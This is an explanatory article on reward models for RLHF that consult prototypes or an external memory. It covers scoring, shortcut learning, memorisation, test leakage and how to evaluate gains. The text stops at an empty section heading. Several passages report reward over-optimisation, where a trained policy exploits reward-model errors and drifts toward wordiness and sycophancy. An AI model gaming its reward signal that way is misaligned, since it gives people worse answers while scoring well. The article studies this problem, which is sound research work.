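# Reward models that use prototypes or an external memory

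## What is a reward model, and what does it mean to give one a memory?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score, a number meant to predict how much people would like the response or whether it is correct. Developers use reward models when they turn a raw language model into an assistant. A language model first learns from a huge body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Predicting text well is not the same as giving answers that people want, so developers then train the model further, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge a sample of responses, a reward model learns to reproduce their judgements, and its scores guide training on far more responses than people could read. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's roots to economics,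 philosophy and optimal control.

The judgements usually come as preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt and a label showing which a person preferred. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests an apology, a reason and a new deadline. The other tells the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it. A labeller marks the polite response as better, and the reward model gets no other feedback on the pair.

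Most reward models keep everything they have learned in their weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. They don't use the preference pairs again after training. A smaller family of reward models also uses stored information when scoring a response, which can be typical examples, past cases with their labels, or written rules.

### From preference pairs to scores

Scoring takes two steps. The network, usually an existing language model, converts the prompt and response together into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text in such a way that similar texts lie close together. A linear layer then multiplies each of those numbers by a learned weight and adds up the products. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, write this as

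$$r(x, y) = u \cdot h(x, y)$$

where x is the prompt, y the response, h the embedding and u the layer's weights. Real embeddings run to hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough for an illustration. Suppose u is (2, −1, 0.5), the polite reply has the embedding (0.6, 0.1, 0.4) and the curt one (0.2, 0.5, 0.4). The polite reply scores 1.2 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.3, and the curt one 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.1.

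The labeller never gave a score, only a choice. The Bradley-Terry formula bridges the gap by turning the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one response to the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here the difference is 1.2, so the formula gives the polite reply a 77% chance of winning. Training adjusts the network and the linear layer to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average, over all preference pairs, of

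$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-})\big)$$

where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. For the student's email this loss is 0.26. Had the labeller preferred the curt reply, it would be 1.46. The push that each pair exerts on its two scores is proportional to the probability the formula still gives to the wrong choice (0.23 here), so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly affect training any more.

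The Bradley-Terry formula is older than language models. Zeng and colleagues place it in a line of work that first described how people tell sensory stimuli apart and how they choose between modes of city transport. They derive it by assuming that a person perceives each option's value plus a random error and picks the option with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, which is skewed, the formula follows exactly. The assumption about how people choose treats every disagreement between labellers as error around one shared set of values, and Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) reject it for that reason in *PAL*.

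The probability and the loss also depend only on the difference between the two replies' scores, so adding 10 to both scores changes neither. Zeng and colleagues point out that the data determine a unique scoring function only if somebody fixes the score of a reference response. A score of 1.3 therefore means little on its own, and nothing in this training makes a 1.3 on one prompt comparable with a 1.3 on another. This complicates any memory that stores such scores from many prompts together.

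### Pairwise accuracy

Researchers test whether a reward model generalizes by running it on preference pairs it did not train on. Its pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half a success, so a model that gives every response the same score gets 50%, the same as guessing. With 150 correct rankings and 4 ties in 200 unseen pairs, the accuracy is 152 out of 200, or 76%.

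The measure ignores the size of the gap, so a preferred response that wins by 0.01 counts as much as one that wins by 5. It also depends heavily on where the unseen pairs come from. Razin and colleagues compared the scoring layer described above with an "implicit" reward model, which has no scoring layer and instead scores a response by how much more probable it is under the trained language model than under a reference model. They trained both kinds on the same data, with the same loss and from the same six starting models. The implicit models were less accurate on paraphrased or translated responses, but did as well or better on mathematics and code, which the training data did not cover. So changing only the last step of scoring, which is where most memories intervene, can help on one kind of unfamiliar data and hurt on another.

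### How the scores train a policy

The language model that learns from the scores is called the policy. Its training pursues a high average score while a penalty holds it near its starting point, since an unrestrained policy would chase the reward model's mistakes. In the form that Zeng and colleagues use, the policy π should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

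where the second term measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference model, and β sets the price of drifting. The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the total is 1.

Suppose the reference model gave the student only these two replies, each half of the time. The trained policy then gives the polite reply 77% of the time with β = 1 and 92% of the time with β = 0.5. If the reward model had swapped the two scores, the policy trained with β = 0.5 would give the curt reply 92% of the time. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) warn of this failure in *Prototypical Reward Network for Data-Efficient RLHF*, where the policy settles on responses that score highly but are wrong.

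There are too many possible responses to list, so algorithms approximate the best policy from samples. In one common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the policy produces several rollouts for a prompt, each a complete answer with its reasoning. The reward model, or a checker that compares answers with the correct one, scores each rollout. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, so scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0 become about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. It then makes the tokens of above-average rollouts more probable and those of below-average rollouts less probable, while capping the size of each step and applying the drift penalty.

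Reward models are also used to select training data and to rank several candidate answers when a user asks a question, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025). The survey distinguishes models that score a finished answer from process-level models, which score every step of the reasoning.

### Judges

A language model can also assess responses without a scoring layer. Developers instruct it in ordinary language to grade a response or pick the better of two, and the model, called a judge, writes out its verdict. If training needs a number, developers can ask the judge whether the response is good and use the probability it assigns to the word "Yes" as the score, a variant that Razin and colleagues also examine. Developers can change the judge's behaviour by editing its instructions, without changing its weights.

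### What a memory adds

An external memory is a collection of items that a reward model consults while it scores and that is stored separately from its weights. The model first finds the items relevant to the new case, a step called retrieval, which most methods do by comparing embeddings. *Sample Efficient Alignment Learning With Episodic Control* (Do, Tran and colleagues, 2025) uses cosine similarity, which multiplies two embeddings number by number, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the embeddings' lengths. It is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Zhang and colleagues use the squared distance, where a smaller value means a closer match.

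The two replies to the student have a cosine similarity of 0.68 and a squared distance of 0.32. They are fairly similar, as expected of two responses to the same question, but their labels are opposite. A memory that finds neighbours by topic alone can therefore return a response with the opposite label.

The stored items differ a good deal between methods:

- Prototypes are embeddings that each stand for a group of similar examples or preferences. One might come to stand for courteous replies to people in authority. They are a borderline case of memory, since training adjusts them together with the weights and a developer cannot simply type in a new one.
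- Labelled examples are individual past cases, such as the polite reply together with the value that a person or another reward model gave it. A developer can add or delete one without retraining the network.
- A graph of past answers holds cases too, but with links between them: from each question to similar questions, and to the reasoning and answers that a language model produced for it.
- Written rules are sentences, for example that advice about writing to a teacher should stay courteous. A person can read and correct them.

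One of three ways to use stored items in the score is to build a new embedding from them, substitute it for the embedding of the new response, and then apply the scoring layer as usual. Proto-RM (Zhang and colleagues) does this with a weighted average of prototypes. In *MemReward* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a second network updates the new case's embedding with information from linked questions in a graph.

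A model can instead average what is stored. Do and colleagues' method, ALEC, has no scoring layer of its own. It scores a new text by averaging the stored values of the text's neighbours, weighted by similarity. If two neighbours have similarities of 0.9 and 0.6 and values of 1.0 and 0.5, the estimate is (0.9 + 0.3) / 1.5 = 0.8. PAL fits here less neatly because it averages points instead of values. It blends prototypes, in proportions learned for each user, into one point that represents the user's ideal, and scores a response by its distance from that point.

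The remaining option is to add text to the model's input. RetrievalPRM and RELIC add retrieved examples, and MemAlign gives a judge stored rules and corrected mistakes.

| What is stored | Replace the embedding | Average what is stored | Add text to the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | Proto-RM | PAL | |
| Labelled examples | | ALEC | RetrievalPRM, RELIC, MemAlign |
| Graph of past answers | MemReward | | |
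| Written rules | | | MemAlign |

The methods in the columns can fail in different ways. Replacing the embedding and averaging both work directly on embeddings, so they are affected by any errors in how the embedding represents similarity between texts. When examples are added as text, the language model has to weigh them itself, and it may make poor use of a relevant example or rely too much on an irrelevant one.

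### Reward models that grade an assistant's memory

The terms "memory" and "reward model" also appear together in research on a different problem. An assistant often processes a very long document or conversation in chunks and keeps running notes, which developers call its memory. A reward model can grade how well the assistant keeps or uses these notes. In that case the memory belongs to the assistant, and the reward model may have none.

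*MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with 2,400 cases, whose contexts run from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Each case contains the original material and two records of how a language model updated its notes, and the reward model has to pick the better record. The researchers made many of the worse records by adding irrelevant information, dropping something critical or skipping updates. In some cases the worse record leads to a wrong answer. When both records lead to correct answers, the better one has more accurate and concise notes.

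They found no reward model designed for the task, so they tested 13 general language models as judges. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 74.75% correct. Qwen2.5-7B got 38.17%, which is worse than guessing because the researchers counted unreadable verdicts as errors.

Two later works trained reward models for this kind of grading. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people judged answers to their own questions, and some of the answers drew on their stored memories. They did not consistently prefer the personalised answers, and existing automatic evaluators favoured those answers more often than the people did. A reward model trained on these judgements predicted the clear preferences of people outside its training data with 72.8% accuracy. The reward model in *All-in-One Memory* (2026) scores each of an assistant's memory operations, because a correct final answer is not enough to identify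 which operations contributed to it.

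## Why add prototypes or a memory to a reward model?

Somebody has to build a reward model's memory, and the model has to search it every time it scores a response. Researchers who think this is worthwhile give four main reasons: human labels are scarce, ordinary reward models learn shortcuts, preferences change, and a person can check a score that comes from stored cases. There is much better evidence that ordinary reward models have these problems than that a memory solves them.

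### Scarce labels

Zhang and colleagues designed Proto-RM for developers who have few preference pairs. They borrowed prototypes from few-shot classification, which means recognising a new category from a handful of labelled examples. The system averages the embeddings of each category's examples and assigns a new case to the category with the nearest average. Averaging partly cancels out the peculiarities of single examples, so the method can work with little data. Researchers had mostly used it on distinct categories, and it is less obvious that it suits preferences between free texts.

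*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes building a very large preference dataset, reports that each labelled pair cost $0.10 to $0.70 and took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. A team of fewer than 20 trained people produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. At those prices, the smallest training set in Zhang and colleagues' experiments (979 pairs) would cost between $98 and $685. The full set of 19,578 pairs would cost at most about $14,000, which few companies would find prohibitive. A shortage of labels matters more when they need expertise or finer detail. Zhong and colleagues, for example, describe manual labels for individual reasoning steps as expensive and hard to scale.

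Good labels are also harder to get than labels in general. When the Skywork team added 12 million uncurated pairs to a small starting set, accuracy hardly changed, but adding curated pairs raised it. People checked fewer than 500,000 of the curated pairs, and an automatic process curated tens of millions more. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) similarly argues that existing reward models often outperform non-expert raters, so only the best annotations still improve them.

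A method that gets more out of a small, careful set of labels would therefore be useful. But the Skywork team got its gains by curating the training data, without a memory, and Zhong and colleagues describe a growing practice of using language models to supply the labels. Where a developer can do either, ordinary training may be enough. The case for prototypes or a memory is strongest when a developer has a few hundred specialist judgements and can't get more cheaply.

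### Shortcuts

A model has learned a shortcut when it relies on a feature that correlates with the right answer in its training data but isn't what makes the answer right. *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting, confident wording and template phrases among the common shortcuts in reward models. If labellers mostly chose the longer of two emails, a reward model could score the polite reply to the professor higher because it is longer, and nobody would notice the error until the model scored a long, curt reply.

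Longer responses appear more often among the preferred ones in preference datasets, according to evidence collected in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), and training a policy on the resulting reward scores greatly amplifies a slight skew. The bias can also run the other way. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), ordinary reward models gave clearly lower scores to longer answers in mathematics.

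Removing the influence of length doesn't solve the problem, because length sometimes matters to people. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites experiments by Bu and colleagues (2025) that weakened the link between length and score in two ways. Both methods lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people favoured the longer response.

A memory might help here. If a new prompt asks for a yes or no, the nearest stored cases might be ones where people preferred a one-word answer, and the model could follow those cases instead of its general tendency.

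### What reward models learn by heart

The most detailed evidence on shortcuts comes from Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* They asked which preference pairs a reward model ranks correctly only because it has trained on them. Their measure, counterfactual memorisation, compares the same kind of model with and without a given pair in its training data:

$$\text{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y^{+} \succ y^{-}) \mid \text{pair in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(y^{+} \succ y^{-}) \mid \text{pair held out}\big]$$

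P is the Bradley-Terry probability that the model assigns to the user's actual choice. If P averages 0.95 when a pair is in the training data and 0.40 when it is not, the pair's CM is 0.55, and the model has largely memorized it. If the averages are 0.95 and 0.90, the CM is 0.05, because the model would have ranked the pair correctly without training on it.

To estimate the two averages, the researchers trained 25 reward models on each of two datasets, leaving each pair out of the training data for five of the models. They held out all of a user's pairs together so that a model could not learn that user's tastes from their other pairs. The models were fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model.

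PRISM has about 57,900 pairs from 1,396 people in 38 countries, who rated responses from 1 to 100. The first-turn responses came from 21 language models. The English part of COMMUNITY has about 137,000 pairs from about 770 people in India and the United States, who picked the best of four responses, all written by one model.

Verhoeven and colleagues then measured 84 features of each response, such as its length, politeness and emotional tone, and added the datasets' information about users and models. They trained a small network to predict from these features how well the reward models would do on a pair. To measure how much each group of features contributed, they used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its input features. The table gives the average size of each group's contribution, for pairs the reward model trained on ("seen") and pairs it did not.

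| Group of features | PRISM, seen | PRISM, unseen | COMMUNITY, seen | COMMUNITY, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote the responses | 0.47 | 0.44 | | |
| Strength of the preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| User's background | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Sycophancy | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

**Memorisation goes to easy pairs.** After training on a pair of responses, the models ranked it better when the user's preference was stronger. The strength of the preference helped much less on unseen pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, since a good reward model would use general rules for the obvious cases and memorise only the difficult ones. The training loss may partly explain their PRISM result, because it included the gap between the user's two ratings. The pattern also appears on COMMUNITY,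 where the loss did not include that gap, although the researchers had to estimate preference strength there from prompts that several users had answered. It is also debatable whether close calls are worth memorising, as a user who rates two responses 61 and 60 may have no real preference.

**The reward models learn facts about the dataset.** In PRISM, the strongest influence was which language model had written the responses. The reward models gave higher scores to responses from certain language models, roughly the ones that users favoured. When users rejected a response from a popular model, performance dropped moderately on pairs seen in training and far more on unseen ones. In COMMUNITY, where one model wrote all the responses, the reward models instead distinguished users with at most a secondary education. They were never given users' education and could only have inferred it from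 prompts and choices. The researchers found no difference in these users' English or topics, but almost all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment.

**Reward models overapply simple rules of thumb.** Length and complexity mattered about twice as much on unseen pairs as on seen ones in both datasets. By default, the models gave higher scores to longer and more complex responses, and to responses that did what the user asked, and they had to learn the exceptions individually. In PRISM, the pairs with the highest CM were typically ones where the user preferred a very brief answer, sometimes a single word. Refusals were another exception. Sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user's view, contributed little overall.

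The study probably exaggerates memorisation, because the researchers deliberately trained for three passes through the data. Accuracy on held-out pairs peaked after one pass, at 65% on PRISM and 72% on COMMUNITY, and fell to 63% and 69% after three. A developer who stopped at the peak would presumably see less memorisation. The estimates are also noisy, because each pair was absent from only five models. The features explained 39% of the variation in CM on PRISM and 33% on COMMUNITY, and their contributions are associations, which do not establish what causes the scores. However, a smaller repeat with a model three times the size gave similar results, with slightly more memorisation and little improvement on unseen pairs.

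Verhoeven and colleagues recommend new training objectives and methods that direct a model towards the causes of preference, and they did not test an external memory. Still, the best argument for a memory in this literature is their third finding, that reward models already store exceptions in their weights but fall back on the rule of thumb on unseen pairs. Retrieval would at least show the model the relevant exceptions, if it found them.

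### Preferences that change

A label records what somebody preferred on one day. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed 404 participants who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks. Each session had 60 choices. Six of them appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their details in shuffled order.

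On average, people changed their answer to a repeated choice 6–20% of the time, and more often when the considerations on each side were closely balanced. The researchers also trained simple models to predict each person's choices. The models' error rates were 5–16% higher for participants whose answers and apparent reasoning were unstable, and the error rates for these participants grew over time.

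A developer can edit a store without waiting for another training run. Zhong and colleagues mention the added complexity and cost of retraining, but the size of the delay seems to be mostly taken for granted. In the kidney study, some participants seemed to have simplified their reasoning over the sessions, while others varied at random, perhaps because they were tired or distracted. Even with quick edits, somebody has to decide whether a changed answer should overwrite the old one, because a store that always keeps the latest answer will keep the noise too. There is good evidence that preferences shift, at least in this one setting, but only an assertion that an editable memory would follow them better than periodic retraining. PAL's prototypes address a further problem, which is that people disagree with each other.

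### Checking where a score came from

With ALEC, a person can read the stored neighbours behind a score and see how much weight each one had. This is an advantage over a scoring layer, and it follows directly from how the score is calculated.

The other designs are less interpretable. Zhang and colleagues cite interpretability as a strength of prototype methods in classification, but a prototype in Proto-RM has no text to read. When a method adds retrieved examples to a language model's input, a person can read the examples but can't easily tell which of them influenced the verdict. Even with ALEC, a person can't tell from the store why the network placed those particular cases close to the new one.

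Other methods can show what a model relies on without a memory. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) introduces BEE, which names a classifier's misleading associations by examining its trained weights, even when the data contain no counterexamples. Verhoeven and colleagues found their shortcuts by training models repeatedly, which takes a lot of compute but needs no memory. People who argue for adding a memory tend not to address whether inspecting stored cases helps people catch more errors than these methods do, which would have to be tested.

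### Would a memory inherit the same shortcuts?

If the embeddings place texts close together because they have similar length or formatting, the nearest stored cases will share those features, and the memory will repeat the shortcut. There is some direct evidence that these embeddings strongly reflect style. Verhoeven and colleagues looked for recurring features in the embeddings of the language model that their reward models started from. In COMMUNITY, the features they could describe most reliably were mainly about whether a response used lists or continuous prose. In PRISM, those features included one-word replies and replies in languages other than English. The stored labels are skewed too, since they come from the same people who tended to choose longer answers.

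The closest controlled test comes from audio. *SpurAudio* (Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, 2026) mixed sounds such as coughing with quieter backgrounds such as church bells, and asked systems to recognise the main sound from a few labelled examples. It then changed the backgrounds so that they no longer predicted the main sound. With five examples per sound, a prototype classifier lost between 8 and 13 percentage points of accuracy, depending on which of four large pretrained audio models it was built on. With CLAP, accuracy fell from 95.3% to 87.0%.

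Storing more examples did not remove the problem. With a small network, going from one example per sound to five widened the loss from 2.3 points to 10.8, although accuracy on the changed backgrounds still rose from 50% to 61%. Abu Ayoub and colleagues blame distance measures that are sensitive to the length of an embedding, and they recommend methods that ignore length, such as cosine similarity. But in their own tests with the large models, a classifier based on cosine similarity alone lost 9 to 12 points, about as much as the prototypes. A method that labels a whole batch of test sounds together, by passing labels between neighbours, lost only 1.5 to 2.6 points, but it is harder to use in a reward model that has to score one response at a time. Because the study tested sounds rather than preferences, it shows how prototypes could fail in a reward model but not how much accuracy they would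 lose.

Stored text in the input can also create a new bias. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests a published Skywork reward model on 291 comparisons between a personalised answer and an ordinary one. People chose the personalised answer 45% of the time. Given stored notes about the user, the reward model chose it 81% of the time and agreed with people's choices in 52.9% of cases, less than the 55% it would have reached by always picking the ordinary answer. Without the notes, it chose the personalised answer 20% of the time and agreed with people's choices in 58.8% of cases. The notes held facts about users rather than labelled cases, and the model had not been trained to use them, so a method that trains on retrieved examples could do better.

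Some alternatives to a memory leave the scoring step unchanged. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) adds training pairs in which neither response is better, chosen for their effect on the model's reliance on misleading features. *Factored Causal Representation Learning* proposes a causal method that changes how the model is trained. With this method, average scores on preferred mathematical answers barely varied with length (the standard deviation across length bands was 0.03). Comparing a memory only with a plain reward model doesn't show whether one of these methods would have worked as well with less effort.

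## How can one tell whether a memory helps on new preference data?

Suppose a developer adds a memory to a reward model, and the model's pairwise accuracy on unseen pairs rises from 68% to 69%. The memory may be helping with unfamiliar material, but the rise could also come from test pairs that closely resemble stored ones, from labels the plain model never had, or from luck in the choice of test pairs.

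### What "new" can mean

The easiest test uses new pairs from the same dataset as the training data. The questions, the labellers and the models that wrote the responses are of the same kind, so the memory probably holds close matches to the new pairs.

New questions are harder, and new response models change the style of the answers even if the questions stay the same. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites an experiment in which replacing some words in the responses with random ones cut a reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7%. Razin and colleagues found a larger effect on a toy task. They trained reward models on handwritten responses that agreed or disagreed with a statement, then paraphrased the responses. The models with a scoring layer still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit ones ranked only about 2% correctly.

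Testing on a new domain or language changes the subject as well as the wording, and the results can depend on the test format. *RM-OPD* (2026) trains specialist judges in three domains and merges them into one. On creative writing, which was not one of those domains, the merged judge picked the best of several responses 52.3% of the time, compared with 47.0% for a judge trained on all three domains at once. When choosing between two responses, the merged judge was less accurate than the other judge (65.0% versus 67.7%).

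New people may disagree with the old ones about the same pair of responses, and text similarity can't predict that. A test for such disagreement has to keep all of each person's pairs in the same data split, as Verhoeven and colleagues did.

When the criteria are new, the right choice depends on what the user asks for. *RMGAP* (2026) starts with four responses in different styles and has a language model write a matching prompt for each. For example, a terse definition of "armed robbery" is paired with a request for a precise legal definition, and a chatty one with a prompt about a safety workshop for teenagers. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the strongest reward models of 2025, ranked 68.0% of these pairs correctly. A memory that retrieves by topic might return the same cases for both prompts, which would not help the reward model tell which response fits which prompt.

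This order is only roughly one of difficulty, and a real test often mixes several kinds.

### What to compare the memory with

The basic control is a reward model without the memory, built on the same base model, trained on the same labels and tuned with the same care. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, trained about 120 reward models, and their scores show how much each of these matters:

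- **Base model.** With the same preference data, reward models built on the raw Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.9, and those built on its instruction-trained version scored 72.8.
- **Tuning.** One base model, trained on one dataset, scored anywhere from 49.8 to 63.5 depending on the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.
- **Labels.** Adding a second dataset raised that model's best score from 63.5 to 68.2.

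A two-point gain over a carelessly tuned baseline is little evidence that the memory helps. The memory also often holds labeled cases that the plain model never trained on, so a fair comparison requires training the plain model on those cases too.

A plain reward model also already does something like consulting past cases. Razin and colleagues worked out how one training step on a preference pair changes the score of some other response, assuming that the embeddings stay fixed:

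$$\Delta r(\bar{x}, \bar{y}) = \eta \, g \; h(\bar{x}, \bar{y}) \cdot \big(h(x, y^{+}) - h(x, y^{-})\big)$$

Here η is the step size and g is the probability that the model still gives to the wrong choice. In the student's email example, g is 0.23 and the difference between the two embeddings is (0.4, −0.4, 0). A new reply with the embedding (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) has a dot product of 0.16 with that difference, so a step of size 1 raises its score by about 0.04. Over all of training, the total change in a reply's score is a sum over all the training pairs, weighted by similarity. Retrieval replaces this fixed sum with a few cases chosen for each new input, and the control shows whether that is an improvement.

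Another control is plain nearest-neighbour voting, which finds, say, the ten most similar stored cases and predicts the majority label, with no further training. If it does as well as the full memory method, the method's other parts are unnecessary.

For methods that add examples to a model's input, the control is the same number of random examples. Even irrelevant examples show the model the format and sort of judgement the developer wants. If accuracy is 68% with no examples, 71% with random ones and 72% with retrieved ones, retrieval accounts for one point of the four-point gain.

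### Near-duplicates between the store and the test set

Leakage means that test material, or something very close to it, is in the training data. Lambert lists several known cases, including NuminaMath, a popular collection of mathematics problems that overlaps with the MATH benchmark.

Leakage can raise scores a lot. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a language model trained three times on all of six benchmarks averaged 53.3% on them, while a model trained only on clean data averaged 42.5%. This is an extreme case, and it involves models that answer questions, not reward models. But a memory may be more vulnerable to leakage than an ordinary model, because retrieval is designed to find the closest match. Picking the best of four responses, for example, produces three preference pairs with the same winner. If a random split puts one of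 those pairs in the store and another in the test set, the memory can get the test pair right just by recognising the winner.

The usual filter for overlap between training and test data looks for shared runs of words. After Lambert found that an early Skywork dataset overlapped with RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, the Skywork team removed every sample that shared a run of more than seven words with the benchmark. Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, points out that a paraphrase gets past such a filter, and that a multiple-choice question with shuffled options can too.

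Wang also tested for overfitting without seeing the training data. In one part of JudgeBench, another benchmark, every prompt ends by asking for the letter of the answer repeated five times. Wang deleted this instruction and the repeated letters, which shouldn't change the correct choice of response. The accuracy of Skywork's flagship model fell from 80.5% to 66.9%, a loss of 21 of the 154 questions. Four related Skywork models lost 4.6 to 5.9 points. This suggests that the flagship had learned the benchmark's template, but it doesn't prove that the benchmark was in its training data, and Wang doesn't claim that it does.

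*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), which documents two open language models, describes a more thorough filter. The filter measures what share of a benchmark question's 8-word and 13-word runs also occurs in a training text. It also cuts both texts into overlapping windows and takes the highest cosine similarity between a window from one and a window from the other. If the share reaches 0.5 or the similarity reaches 0.75, a judge reads both texts and decides whether the overlap is serious enough to remove the training text.

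Developers could run the same procedure with the store in place of the training data. They would need to compare the responses as well, since the Nemotron filter compares only prompts. The threshold is a judgement call, because a memory is supposed to use similar cases, and a very strict filter would remove its legitimate advantage. Reporting accuracy separately for test pairs with close, moderate and distant matches in the store would be more informative.

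### How far scores fell on RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 as a harder successor to RewardBench. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had asked AI models. The researchers also checked the prompts for overlap with twenty common tests of finished language models. For most prompts, a reward model must pick the one right response out of four, so random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

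Leading models scored about 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on RewardBench. One model the researchers trained scored 85.9% on RewardBench and 68.0% on the new benchmark.

This drop does not measure the size of the leakage. The researchers did not compare scores before and after removing prompts that resemble the reward models' training data, and their overlap check covered other material. The new format could account for much of the drop. If the comparisons were independent, a model that wins 85.9% of pairs would beat three wrong responses only 63% of the time (0.859³). The expected figure is somewhat higher because all three comparisons include the same right response. The new benchmark also covers harder skills, such as following exact instructions, where most of the leading models scored below 60%.

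### How much of a gain could be chance

If a model ranks a share p of n independent pairs correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a reward model's measured accuracy is 68% on 1,000 preference pairs, the standard error is about 1.5 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.9 points, either way, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 65.1% to 70.9%. A one-point gain from adding a memory is well inside that range. Narrowing the interval to one point either way would take about 8,400 pairs.

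A paired test does better with the same data. Both models score the same pairs, and only the pairs on which they disagree count. If the model with the memory is right on b of these and the plain model on c, the gain is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose the models disagree on 20 of the 1,000 pairs, and the memory is right on 15 of them. The gain is 1 point with a margin of error of 0.9 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If they disagree on 100 pairs and the memory is right on 55, the gain is still 1 point, but the margin of error is 2.0 points, so the gain could be due to chance. At that rate of disagreement, a test needs roughly 7,800 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point gain.

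In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) start with a large pool of unlabelled prompts, select the responses on which two reward models differ most, and ask a trusted judge which model is right. This needs far fewer labels, but because it only compares the models where they disagree, it doesn't show how often either is right overall.

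These calculations assume that the pairs are independent. *RMGAP* derives 12 prompts from each set of four responses, so a model that misjudges one response will probably fail on several prompts. With m related items in each group and a correlation of ρ between them, n items count as about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ were 0.3, 1,200 such prompts would count as about 280, and the interval would widen from ±2.6 points to ±5.5. The interval also leaves out variation between training runs, which is why Razin and colleagues trained each of their models three times.

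### Why higher accuracy need not give a better policy

Pairwise accuracy is measured on a fixed set of responses, so it doesn't show how far a policy in training will exploit the reward model's mistakes. In reward over-optimisation, further training keeps raising the reward model's scores while people judge the responses to be no better, or worse. Verhoeven and colleagues mention wordiness and sycophancy among its signs in today's chat models.

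Selecting the highest-scoring response can raise the score without improving quality. Suppose 16 responses are equally good, and their scores differ only because of random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The top response will score 1.77 above the mean on average, or 3.24 above it if there are 1,000 responses.

Malik and colleagues tested how well scores on their benchmark predict a reward model's usefulness. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers from a language model, and the benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the picks. The result was less clear when they used 17 reward models to train the same policy with proximal policy optimisation, an older relative of GRPO. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks.

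| Reward models | Score on RewardBench 2 | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 9 that matched the policy's model family and training prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 3 deliberately spoiled with reversed labels | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
| 5 with a different base model or different training prompts | 65.6–72.9 | 54.5–58.5 |

Among the nine matched models, a 19-point gap in benchmark score made almost no difference to the policy. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.6, and the reward model with the highest score (72.9) barely improved the policy. The table doesn't measure over-optimisation directly because it shows each policy at its best point during training, which would hide any later decline.

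The older paper *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) similarly found that, among the top reward models of the time, higher RewardBench scores were correlated with worse policies. Lambert calls this kind of accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" in *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject.

A study that reports only a memory's accuracy doesn't show whether the memory would train a better policy. To find out, researchers would have to train one policy with the memory and one without, then assess both with something other than the reward model. Even a higher benchmark score can be misleading, because, as Lambert notes, training on random rewards can raise a language model's score if the model has already seen material close to the benchmark. A run with random rewards is therefore a useful control here too.

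## How does a reward model built on prototypes score a response?

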